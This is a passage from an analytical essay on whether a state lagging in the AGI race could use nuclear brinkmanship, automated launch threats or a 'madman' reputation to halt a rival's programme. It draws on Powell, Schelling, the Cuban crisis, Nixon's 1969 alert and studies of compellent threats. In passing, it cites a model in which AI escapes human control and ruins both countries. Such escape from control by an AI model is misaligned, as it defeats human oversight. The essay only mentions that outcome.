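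The lagging state loses this advantage if American leaders are also afraid of coming second. Most estimates put China less than a year behind, so China could take the lead if the United States alone halted for a year. American leaders might then value yielding at −20 too, and both countries would have a critical risk of 27 per cent. Neither government could observe how bad the other thought losing would be, so each might expect to outlast its rival. In Powell's model, the danger of a crisis comes from this uncertainty.

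A lagging state could improve its chances by asking for less. If China offered to halt at the same time, American leaders would be less afraid of being overtaken, and in this example their critical risk would fall back towards 9 per cent. Russia would find such an offer harder to make, because it has no frontier programme to give up and forcing America to halt would put China in the lead.

Better missile defence would change the contest long before it made a disarming strike possible. If interceptors designed with AI halved the damage that American leaders expected from a war, those leaders would value war at −50. With yielding still at −20, their critical risk would rise to 50 per cent, against 27 per cent for China. Powell reached a similar conclusion about the missile defences against small nuclear states that President George W. Bush ordered in 2002. He argued that unless the defences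 were extremely effective, they would probably make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely, because Washington would press its interests harder. He expected this change in behaviour to be modest unless the defences were very good. Still, a lagging state that sees its rival's defences improving has a reason to start the contest early.

If losing the race were as bad as nuclear war, the formula would give a critical risk of 100 per cent, and no threat of war could stop either side. Tan (2026) gets a related result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models a race to deploy AGI. The catastrophe in the model is an AI that escapes human control and ruins both countries, whichever of them built it. Each country faces that ruin whether or not it deploys first, so the ruin doesn't affect its decision, and even an enormous catastrophe doesn't slow the race.

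Tan thinks this overturns the logic of mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear threat differs from a runaway AI because the leading state can end the threat by complying. The danger is therefore a reason to stop, unless the leading state expects to face the same danger after complying. This is why a threat without believable assurance is so weak. Tan also assumes that the country in second place gets almost nothing. If second place were tolerable, a large enough risk could still deter the leader.

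### Cuba in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case of brinkmanship. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy considered bombing the sites but chose a naval blockade. He announced it on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons circled in the air, and their command went to the alert level just below war.

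Over the next few days several things happened that neither leader had ordered. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. American sailors dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

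The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose findings Powell cites, concluded that leading officials believed nuclear war could come without either side coolly deciding to start one. They were willing to accept some of that risk and deliberately manipulated it to limit Soviet options. Some critics object that Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were far too cautious to fit the theory. Powell replies that brinkmanship doesn't require boldness, because a leader who hates raising the risk may still do so if he hates backing down more.

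On 28 October, six days after Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Soviet ships carried the missiles home on deck, where American pilots could see and count them. Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November.

Kennedy's demand was compellence, so the Cuban crisis shows that a shared risk of nuclear war can help make a nuclear-armed rival reverse something it is already doing. But he also made concessions, and he had advantages that a lagging state would lack. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union at the time, and its navy controlled the waters around Cuba, whereas neither Russia nor China could blockade American data centres.

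The decades of relative calm after the Cuban missile crisis may also be a poor guide to a crisis over AGI. Powell quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who observed that the early Cold War was much less reassuring because the two sides had not yet learned from the crises over Berlin and Cuba how far they could go. The United States, Russia and China have had no comparable crisis over AI, and each could misjudge how much risk the others would accept.

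### A crisis that lasts for years

Schelling held that a threat that works by creating danger requires the rival to be able to comply soon enough to keep the total risk tolerable. He gave the example of a 1 per cent risk of disaster for each week in which the rival refuses. That comes to about 2 per cent over two weeks and about 41 per cent over a year.

An AI programme runs for months or years, so even a much lower risk adds up. If the chance of war is 1 per cent each month, the chance of getting through a year without one is 0.99 to the power of 12, or about 89 per cent, which leaves a total risk of about 11 per cent. The table shows how the total grows if the monthly risk stays the same.

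| Monthly risk of war | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 6% | 11% | 17% |
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 21% | 30% |
| 2% | 11% | 22% | 38% | 52% |

If the risk is 1 per cent a month, the cumulative risk passes 9 per cent during the tenth month and 27 per cent during the 32nd. The lagging state runs the same risk as its rival. If it expects to keep up the pressure for two years, it must either accept a cumulative risk that few leaders would choose or keep the monthly risk so low that its rival can tolerate it.

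Leaders could still end up taking more risk than they would have accepted at the start. After ten months of danger, a government can't undo the risk it has already run, so it considers only the risk still to come. If it thinks the rival will give in next month, it may hold on for another month, then repeat the same reasoning when that month ends.

The leading state can also win by reaching AGI during the crisis. In Powell's model, a crisis ends only when one side quits or a war begins. Powell credits Barry Nalebuff with showing that if danger builds up faster, both states drop out sooner and run the same total risk. But if American leaders expected to reach AGI in six months and to be safe from coercion after that, the speed would matter. With a 1 per cent risk of war each month, they would face a total risk of about 6 per cent, so a government with a critical risk of 9 per cent would carry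 on. The lagging state would have to raise the monthly risk to about 1.6 per cent to make stopping worthwhile, and the closer its rival was to AGI, the higher that monthly risk would have to be.

A lagging state would also struggle to keep the danger steady. Crews on high alert get tired and make mistakes, which raises the actual risk. But a rival that has watched bombers circle for six months without an accident may stop worrying about them, and both states would then be running the risk without it putting pressure on either.

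Compliance would be slower and harder to see than it was in the Cuban missile crisis. A president could, in an afternoon, order every AGI laboratory to stop work, but aerial photographs could not show that training had ended everywhere, and proving it could take months. The lagging state might keep its forces on alert until it was satisfied. The leading state would then still face the risk of nuclear war after complying, which makes yielding less attractive.

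Brinkmanship suits a short dispute over one visible step better than a campaign against a whole research programme. For example, if the leading state were about to put many missile interceptors into orbit, a lagging state could create a crisis over the launches. The leading state could end the danger within days by holding off the launches, and satellites could confirm that it had done so.

### Handing the decision to a machine

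Schelling thought that a threat might be less dangerous if it was more automatic, because the rival would have less reason to test whether its owner would back down. The Soviet Perimeter system, which could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker, was partway to his imaginary roulette box. A computer that could launch weapons by itself would be closer. Putting forces on alert or delegating authority to officers still leaves the decision to fire with a person, who might refuse, whereas a computer would not hold back to save its country unless somebody had programmed it to.

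Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether people find automated nuclear threats more convincing. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

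In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. Those who read about the automated threat rated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's line 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did. They were also more opposed to crossing it, with 20 per cent strongly against, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Between 42 and 47 per cent of each group still supported crossing the line. The automated threat also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points.

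Some of the wording in that study may have exaggerated the difference. One version included a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and ran the experiment again in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. Participants still found the automated threat more credible. It also seemed to make them less willing to cross the line, but that difference was no longer statistically significant.

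The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. If automation made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 50. But the members didn't find the automated threat more credible, and put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases.

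The parliamentarians' answers are puzzling, because the theory predicts that a more believable threat works better. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. The politicians may also have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down from something unprecedented. The results are modest evidence that automation helps the state making the threat. The parliamentary sample was small, nobody's life was at risk, and the scenario assumed that everyone knew the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to convince its rival of that.

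It would also be hard to automate a nuclear threat that is triggered by a rival's progress towards AGI. Radar and infrared satellites can detect a missile launch, but no sensor can detect that a laboratory has trained a dangerous model. People would have to make that judgement and enter it into the system, which would restore the human choice that automation was supposed to remove. A state that is behind in the race could still automate its response to an attack and then provoke a crisis, so that any clash would be more likely to lead to nuclear war.

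China would be going back on its word if it gave AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Xi Jinping and then-President Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have that authority. An American defence law for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no such commitment.

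Automation would be especially risky for a state that is behind in AI. AI Frontiers warns that a system trusted with nuclear decisions would have to work even when opponents manipulate its data, and that engineers have found this very hard to achieve. A more advanced rival might be able to hide a real attack from the system. The rival might also set the system off by mistake while trying to disable it.

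## Does it help a leader to seem irrational?

The madman theory holds that a leader gains bargaining power by seeming irrational enough to carry out a threat that would ruin his own country. A sane leader can make a nuclear threat work through brinkmanship, which creates a real danger of accidental war. A leader whom the rival considers mad might not need that danger, because the rival could believe he would start the war on purpose. If the theory is right, a lagging state could make its threats over AGI more believable by making its leader seem irrational to Washington.

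Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it can be wise to pretend to be mad. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) credits two early Cold War strategists, Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas Schelling, with outlining the modern version of this idea. Ellsberg lectured in 1959 on the political uses of madness, and Schelling observed that being plainly rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. President Richard Nixon then tried to put the theory into practice. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, later recalled him calling it the "Madman Theory".

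Nixon had learned to believe in nuclear threats as Dwight Eisenhower's vice president. Eisenhower claimed that a nuclear warning to China, sent through India's prime minister in 1953, had played a decisive part in ending the Korean War. But State Department officials who searched the files in 1965 found only vaguer signals, according to an online collection by the historian Jeffrey Kimball and William Burr of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents (Burr and Kimball 2015). Burr and Kimball think those signals were probably not critical to ending the war.

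### Stronger threats, weaker promises

A reputation for madness changes how much risk a rival expects a leader to accept. In the earlier example of critical risk, a leader who valued winning at 10, yielding at 0 and war at −100 would accept up to about a 9 per cent risk of war. If his rival believes that he values war at only −20, the rival will expect him to accept a risk of up to about 33 per cent. A sane leader can also have this reputation if he cares so much about one cause that destruction seems tolerable to him, or if he is so impulsive that nobody can predict what he will do when angry.

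But the same reputation makes it harder for the rival to believe that giving in will prevent an attack, and his threat needs that belief to work. A leader who ignores the costs of war might attack anyway or come back with a new demand. The political scientist Roseanne McManus makes this objection in a talk, *Crazy Like a Fox?*, and thinks the problem is worst when the reputation for madness is very strong.

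An example shows why a moderate reputation for irrationality might help a leader while an extreme one does harm. Suppose the rival would lose 5 units by conceding and 100 by going to war. The percentages below are illustrative.

| How the leader seems | Risk of war if the rival refuses | Risk of war if it complies | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
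| Sane | 2% | 0% | 2 | 5 |
| Somewhat mad | 20% | 5% | 20 | 10 |
| Very mad | 30% | 28% | 30 | 33 |

The rival complies only in the second row. To comply, it must expect that doing so will lower the risk of war by more than five percentage points, and complying with a very mad leader lowers the risk by only two.

### Nixon's secret alert of October 1969

Nixon took office in January 1969 wanting a settlement in Vietnam that would let American troops leave without the government they supported in Saigon collapsing immediately. He thought the Soviet Union could bring this about, and told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that Moscow supplied 85 per cent of North Vietnam's weapons. In March his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, sent him a paper proposing to make the Soviets worry that "we are losing our patience and may get out of control".

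The first moves were conventional. That spring the US Navy practised laying mines in the Philippines, hoping that North Vietnam would expect it to mine the port of Haiphong, but the ruse failed. In July Nixon warned Hanoi through a French intermediary that he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force" if the Paris peace talks had produced nothing by 1 November. His aides planned a campaign of mining and bombing, known as DUCK HOOK, to follow the deadline. One planning paper from September included nuclear strikes on three mountain passes into Laos and on two railway lines to China.

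Nixon cancelled the campaign in October. He worried about the large anti-war demonstrations planned for that month and the next, and his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, argued that the attack would not be decisive. Nixon had already issued a threat with a deadline, and he no longer meant to carry it out. He ordered a secret nuclear alert instead of the attack.

The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. The air force stopped its bombers' training flights so that more aircraft would be ready for war. The navy had orders to keep as many missile submarines at sea as it could, and American warships manoeuvred in the Atlantic, the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. One of them, the destroyer *Orleck*, shadowed a Soviet merchant ship on its way to Haiphong. In the last four days, B-52 bombers flew with nuclear weapons on board. The historian Jeremi Suri counts 18 of them. His *Richard Nixon's Secret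 Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam* describes them racing towards the Soviet border, but the air force order in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, a collection by Burr and Kimball (2002), assigned them to an orbit over eastern Alaska.

Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to notice all this and Soviet leaders to conclude that he was preparing to escalate in Vietnam around 1 November, perhaps with nuclear weapons. He hoped they would then press Hanoi to compromise. In preparation, he telephoned Kissinger on 27 September while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. As arranged, Kissinger passed on the message that the train had left the station. On 17 October Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnamese.

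The Pentagon tried to make Nixon look reckless while avoiding dangerous actions. In one order, in a file from the National Security Archive, it told commanders that their actions should be "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening. Planners rejected extra spy flights along the Soviet border because they risked an incident.

The alert still created dangers that the White House hadn't planned. The Pentagon had scheduled its annual rehearsal of nuclear war for the same weeks. A Defense Intelligence Agency official warned that Soviet listeners might intercept a practice order to use nuclear weapons while watching real American forces raise their readiness. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird cut the rehearsal back to officials in the Washington area.

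### What Moscow made of it

Soviet ships reacted to the American vessels in the Gulf of Aden, and according to a CIA memorandum, one other Soviet activity might have reflected interest in the grounded flights. But on 27 October the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern. The 1 November deadline passed without an attack. Burr and Kimball found no effect on Moscow's Vietnam policy or on Hanoi's position in Paris. Nixon turned to a slower plan of withdrawing American troops while building up South Vietnam's army.

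The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests that the Soviets may have stayed silent because they didn't care, didn't notice, or had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon believed. If Moscow couldn't have gotten North Vietnam to agree, a reputation for madness wouldn't have helped Nixon.

Historians also disagree about what the alert was for. Burr and Kimball link it to Vietnam, as does *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003). The other explanation is that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China, whose border dispute with the Soviet Union had turned violent that year. State Department historians could not settle the question even with full access to the classified record, according to the Federation of American Scientists article *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. Kissinger's memoirs offer some support for the China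 explanation, since he wrote that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" over Soviet threats to Chinese facilities.

The evidence that the alert was about Vietnam is stronger than the evidence that it was about the Chinese border. Haldeman wrote his diary during the alert, whereas Kissinger wrote his memoirs years later and did not mention the alert by name. The planning papers refer to 1 November, the deadline Nixon had given Hanoi, and ships bound for the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong had nothing to do with the Chinese border. Nixon may have had both aims.

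Whichever reading is right, the alert's purpose was unclear. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote afterwards that he could not judge whether the operation had succeeded because its objectives were "unknown". If the most senior American officer didn't know what the alert was for, Soviet analysts had little chance of working it out from radio silence and grounded aircraft.

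Sagan and Suri conclude that the alert "produced the worst of all worlds", because it was both dangerous and ineffective. That is fair, but the alert was a weak test of the madman theory. Nixon attached no explicit demand to it and hid it from the public, and the commanders running it had instructions not to alarm anyone. A leader who threatened openly and often might have had more effect.

### Do leaders with a reputation for madness get their way?

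A single failure can't show how such leaders usually fare, so McManus compared many of them. She used news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness, then tested whether those leaders were better at deterring challenges and winning crises. McManus (2017), discussing an early version of this work, concluded that leaders can't often gain much from seeming mad. The published article, *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021), finds that a reputation for madness harms general deterrence, the ability to discourage challenges in ordinary times. In a crisis, the reputation sometimes hurts but may help under certain conditions. McManus attributes the harm to a commitment problem, the difficulty with promises listed in the table's last row.

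Leaders who seem mad may differ from other leaders in ways that also affect whether they win, such as ruling weaker or more isolated countries, and the study's statistical controls can only partly separate these effects. In a correction, McManus (2019) reported that she had miscoded one of the controls, each state's share of military capabilities. Correcting the error changed all the main results, but she says that most of the changes do not affect the substantive conclusions.

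An experiment avoids some of this difficulty, because the researcher can describe the same leader as mad to some participants and not to others. Schwartz, who also worked on the study of automated nuclear threats, ran five survey experiments on perceived madness, and the results support the theory more than McManus's data do. Perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it did the leader significant harm at home, which Schwartz thinks could cancel out part of the gain. A rival that sees a leader losing support may expect the leader's own side to restrain him.

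That disadvantage at home is probably smaller for Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping than for an elected president, though both still depend on officials and officers who would die in the war they threatened. The advantage abroad is also uncertain, because people answering a survey don't spend weeks arguing over whether a threat is real, as a government would.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Survey respondents typically consider one confrontation, where the obvious question is whether the threat is credible. McManus's data cover leaders whose rivals had time to form a view of them and also had to decide whether a deal would last.

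Some recent commentary applies the theory to Donald Trump. Latham (2026) writes that the White House appears to treat erratic behaviour as an asset, with tariffs and military options that come and go. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* acknowledges that the tariffs could have a strategic logic but predicts that a flaw in the strategy will make them fail. Tariffs are a poor guide to nuclear threats because a president can impose a tariff to show he is serious and lift it days later, whereas he cannot reverse a nuclear strike.

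Putin, whose threats over Ukraine are the most familiar recent example, may not fit the theory. A commentary in Fair Observer argues that Putin has extreme aims but behaves consistently, whereas Trump is hard to read. If that is right, Putin's threats depend on rivals believing that he cares intensely about particular things. That belief makes his threats more credible and undermines his promises less than seeming irrational would, because a rival can work out what would satisfy him.

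### Frightening a research programme

Khrushchev could end the Cuban missile crisis by ordering his own forces to withdraw. An American president who wanted to halt AGI development would have to stop several private companies from working on it for years, through elections, lawsuits and pressure from investors. The lagging state would face a version of Nixon's problem, because it would be frightening the American government in order to change what companies do. Washington has more control over American companies than Moscow had over Hanoi, but it would have to keep using that control long after the initial fear had faded.

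AI companies would not notice a secret nuclear alert. Their executives don't track bomber flights, and during the 1969 alert even American commanders had to guess why the bombers were flying. The companies would notice a public threat, but then the president would have to back down in front of voters, and executives could argue that a country facing an unstable nuclear rival needs better AI more than ever.

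Unpredictability is also poorly suited to a demand that must be kept up for a long time. To keep a research programme shut, the lagging state's leader would have to want the same thing month after month, and show it. If he seemed to lose interest, the companies would have a reason to resume. If he kept repeating the threat and nothing happened, American officials would gradually decide that he was more rational than he had seemed.

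The problem is worse when the concession is larger. Leaders who feared that a rival would overtake them might value giving up AGI at −20, as in the earlier example, rather than −5. Against the somewhat mad leader in the table, they would then face an expected loss of 25 if they complied and 20 if they refused, so they would refuse. They would also have a new reason to continue the research, because AGI might help them build defences against a rival they think might launch missiles on impulse.

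The lagging state's own armed forces might not cooperate either. According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, in less than three weeks American officers and officials resisted some of Nixon's orders, ignored others and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked, to suit their own organisations. Over several years, a leader who relied on seeming out of control would give his commanders many more chances to ignore him or to go too far.

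Like brinkmanship, seeming irrational is more likely to work when it aims to prevent a single step, such as a president launching missile interceptors. Even then, the lagging state's leader would do better to seem fanatically opposed to interceptors than erratic in general, because the president could then expect the danger to end if the interceptors weren't launched.

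## How often have nuclear threats changed a rival's behaviour?

Nuclear-armed states usually fail when they threaten another country to make it change course, and somewhat more often than states without nuclear weapons. But very few of these threats were nuclear, so political scientists disagree about what the failures mean for nuclear coercion. Russia's threats over Ukraine since 2022 are a more direct test, because Russian officials have mentioned nuclear weapons openly and often.

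### Demands by nuclear-armed states

The best-known figures come from two political scientists, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), they argued that nuclear weapons are uniquely poor tools for compelling a rival to change its behaviour. They gave fuller results in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. They used a database that Sechser introduced in *Militarized Compellent Threats* (2011). Until then, most scholars had relied on databases that did not separate threats meant to deter from threats meant to compel.

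Sechser's database covers 1918 to 2001 and contains 210 compellent threats. Some threats had more than one challenger, so there are 242 challenger-target pairs. The database counts a case only if the challenger demands a material change in the status quo and threatens force if the target refuses. The challenger may state the threat or imply it, for example by moving troops. Demands between states already at war don't count.

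A threat counts as a success only if the target voluntarily meets every demand and the challenger uses no military force. The 1990 American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait is therefore classed as a failure, even though an American-led coalition drove Iraq out the following year.

About 50 of the 242 challengers had nuclear weapons, and ten of those succeeded, a rate of about 20 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for challengers without nuclear weapons. Nuclear challengers did no better against non-nuclear targets, succeeding 16 per cent of the time.

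Sechser and Fuhrmann then adjusted for other influences, such as conventional military strength and the importance of the issue. Their model predicted success rates of 29 per cent for nuclear challengers and 41 per cent for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. They therefore conclude only that they found no sign of a benefit from nuclear weapons, not that the weapons make a state's demands less effective. The result stayed the same when they counted partial compliance as success and allowed the challenger to use limited force.

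These figures measure how often nuclear-armed states got their way, not how often nuclear threats worked. The ten successes come from seven crises, and a challenger implied a nuclear attack in only two of those crises, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962. When the United States made Haiti's rulers restore the elected president in 1994, for example, nobody suggested that it might use nuclear weapons.

Most of the targets also had no nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann list 51 demands by nuclear-armed states, only seven of which were made to another nuclear power. Three succeeded: the Soviet demand that Britain leave the Suez Canal region, and American demands that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962 and stop building a submarine base there in 1970. A lagging state's threat against the United States over AGI would belong to this group, but seven cases are far too few to give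 a reliable success rate.

### Why nuclear weapons are poor tools for making demands

A demand is more convincing if the challenger could take what it wants by force, because the target then expects to lose it anyway. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that nuclear weapons can't capture a town, free hostages or find a fugitive. A nuclear attack on a disputed city might destroy it. In 2001 the American nuclear arsenal did not help persuade Afghanistan's government to hand over Osama bin Laden.

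A challenger could threaten to punish the target instead, perhaps by destroying its capital. But carrying out that threat could bring sanctions and isolation, encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons, and turn neutral states into enemies. Few demands are important enough to justify those consequences. Sechser and Fuhrmann examined 41 failed demands by nuclear-armed states and found none in which the survival of the challenger or its government was at stake. Britain cared enough about the Falkland Islands to fight Argentina for them in 1982, but it would have survived losing them.

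Leaders have seldom tried brinkmanship, which is supposed to solve this problem. Nuclear-armed challengers made a show of military force in 78 per cent of cases, hardly more than the 74 per cent for other challengers. Among the 41 failures, Sechser and Fuhrmann found significant nuclear brinkmanship only in the Soviet-Chinese crisis of 1969 and the Indian-Pakistani crisis of 2001–02. They think that leaders dislike giving up control and that rivals know this.

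The low success rate is good evidence that owning nuclear weapons doesn't make ordinary demands more effective. Because brinkmanship is rare, the rate is much weaker evidence about demands from a government desperate enough to put its missiles on alert and keep them there.

### Studies that find an advantage

Other researchers have found that nuclear weapons do help states win crises. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) found that in crises from 1945 to 2000, nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail over non-nuclear states. These crises also tended to be shorter than crises between two non-nuclear states. But the advantage disappeared or shrank when both sides had nuclear weapons, as they would in a dispute between the United States and either Russia or China.

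*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) covers 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises with nuclear powers on both sides. Matthew Kroenig argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its rival would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a higher risk of one. His theory resembles the critical-risk formula. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he reports that the state with more nuclear weapons was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

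If Kroenig is right, China's much smaller arsenal would put it at a serious disadvantage against the United States, but Russia would not have this problem. However, Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in the draft article *Compelling with the Bomb* that extra warheads give no real bargaining advantage once each side can destroy everything the other values.

Kroenig's data have a more basic weakness as evidence about threats, because they record who won a crisis, not whether one state made another comply. He used the same crisis database as Beardsley and Asal. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85 per cent of its crises involve no coercive threat. In one of these, Belgian paratroopers flew to the Congo in American aircraft in 1964 and rescued hundreds of hostages from rebels. The database lists this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because Moscow had denounced the rescue, but the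 United States had not threatened the Soviet Union.

Downes and Glaser checked how many cases in each study included both a demand for change and an open or implied threat to use nuclear weapons.

| Study | What it covers | Number of pairs | Share with a nuclear threat and a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Demands by nuclear-armed states | About 50 | 12% |
| Beardsley and Asal | Crises with at least one nuclear-armed state | 79 | 6% |
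| Kroenig | Crises with nuclear-armed states on both sides | 52 | 17% |

Kroenig defended his data on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, by pointing out that scholars had long accepted the crisis database and that his result held in many tests. But Higgins and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the result disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the model. They linked success to an assured second-strike capability rather than to a larger arsenal. If they are right, a lagging state has another reason to worry about AGI, since losing its second-strike capability could weaken its position in every later crisis.

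Another problem with Sechser and Fuhrmann's data is that powerful states may demand more. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives the example of a strong state that demands 90 per cent of a disputed prize and a weak state that demands 30 per cent. If each succeeds half the time, the strong state gains an average of 45 per cent of the prize and the weak one 15 per cent. Nuclear weapons could therefore bring their owners larger concessions without raising their success rate.

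Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear states failed because they asked for more than other states did. They classed demands over territory or the target's leadership as high stakes. These made up only 51 per cent of demands by nuclear challengers, compared with 72 per cent of demands by other challengers, which makes that explanation less likely. But the categories are crude. A demand to stop developing AGI would count as a policy issue, and thus as low stakes, even if both governments considered it vital.

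Researchers may disagree partly because they are looking for a single answer. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, argue that nuclear crises follow different logics, so results can be expected to change with the cases and coding a researcher chooses. A commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says that conclusions about nuclear leverage depend on a few key cases.

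### Ten nuclear threats since 1945

Downes and Glaser found just ten cases since 1945 of a state demanding a change and openly or tacitly threatening to use nuclear weapons if it didn't get one. They excluded crises in which nuclear weapons were only in the background. They count three of the ten threats as successes: the American threat to keep dropping atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969.

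None of the three cases is a clear success for nuclear threats against a nuclear power. Japan had no nuclear weapons, the United States had already destroyed Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union attacked three days later. In the Cuban missile crisis, both leaders made concessions. In 1969 China agreed only to discuss a disputed border, and it conceded nothing in the talks.

If Japan in 1945 and Egypt in 1973 are left out because neither had nuclear weapons, two of the remaining eight threats succeeded. The success rate is very uncertain with so few cases. For three successes in all ten threats, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, assuming each threat had the same independent chance of success.

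A single disputed case can also change the success rate. Downes and Glaser exclude the nuclear warning that Eisenhower claimed to have sent China over Korea in 1953, because none of the supposed ways of delivering it stands up to scrutiny. Counting it as a success would raise the rate from 30 to 36 per cent.

Researchers agree that the Soviet Union made a nuclear threat over Suez but classify the outcome differently. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in late October 1956 after its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to the British and French leaders demanding that they stop. He asked what would happen to Britain if stronger states attacked it with "rocket weapons". The next day Britain and France agreed to a ceasefire.

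Sechser and Fuhrmann count Suez as two successes, one against each country, because both did what Moscow wanted. They add that the effect of nuclear weapons was ambiguous. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure. The Soviet Union could not yet hit either country with nuclear weapons, the British prime minister doesn't seem to have been very worried, and scholars almost unanimously attribute the retreat to American economic pressure. The economic explanation is more convincing, because the United States could seriously damage the British economy straight away. If Sechser and Fuhrmann counted Suez as a failure, their success rate for nuclear challengers would fall from about 20 to 16 per cent.

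Downes and Glaser think the success of a nuclear threat depends partly on whether the target expected it. A government that expects a threat, and doesn't care enough about the dispute to face one, will usually back down early or avoid the crisis. The governments that remain are unusually determined, so the size of each side's arsenal no longer predicts who will win. The result depends instead on what each side does to show how much it cares. If the threat is a surprise, the target has had no chance to back out beforehand, so a large nuclear advantage should help the state making the threat.

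The argument in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) can explain Japan's surrender and China's return to talks, but there are so few cases that almost any theory with several variables could be made to fit them.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

When Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he warned other countries not to interfere, and three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. He was mainly trying to deter NATO from joining the war. That spring, NATO governments ruled out sending troops or shooting down Russian aircraft over Ukraine. Putin's threats may have had little effect on that decision, since those governments already had good reason to avoid fighting a nuclear power.

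Russia had less success stopping arms deliveries. The United States sent Ukraine rocket launchers in the summer of 2022 but held back ATACMS, a longer-range missile, until autumn 2023. American-made F-16 fighters reached Ukraine in 2024, more than two years after the invasion. The United States didn't let Ukraine fire ATACMS deep into Russia until November 2024.

American officials sometimes acknowledged that fear of escalation contributed to these delays. They also cited small missile stocks and the time needed to train pilots, so nobody can say how many months of delay the nuclear threats caused. In each case the threats may have delayed the step, but they did not prevent it.

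Russia's threats also failed to protect some of the land it claimed. In September 2022 Putin announced that he was annexing four Ukrainian regions and promised to defend Russian territory with every means available. Six weeks later Ukrainian troops retook Kherson, the capital of one of those regions. In August 2024 they crossed into Russia itself and occupied part of the Kursk region. Putin did not use nuclear weapons either time.

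Russian officials pressed their nuclear threats especially hard over long-range missile strikes. In September 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, complained that Western leaders thought Russia would only ever talk about nuclear weapons, and warned that Russia's patience would run out (*Медведев*, 2024, from the Bulgarian broadcaster Eurocom). On 2 November he said the United States would be seriously mistaken to believe that Russia wouldn't use nuclear weapons when its existence was at stake (*Μεντβέντεφ*, from the Greek site Enikos). Washington approved the strikes later that month.

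Putin then signed a revised nuclear doctrine that allows a nuclear response to some conventional attacks, and Medvedev said that the Third World War had begun. Ukraine kept firing the missiles. Some Russian officials had already noticed that their warnings were becoming less effective. Realitatea's Romanian report *Kremlinul s-a sucit* quotes a source who had told the *Washington Post* in September that the threats had become more frequent and no longer scared anyone.

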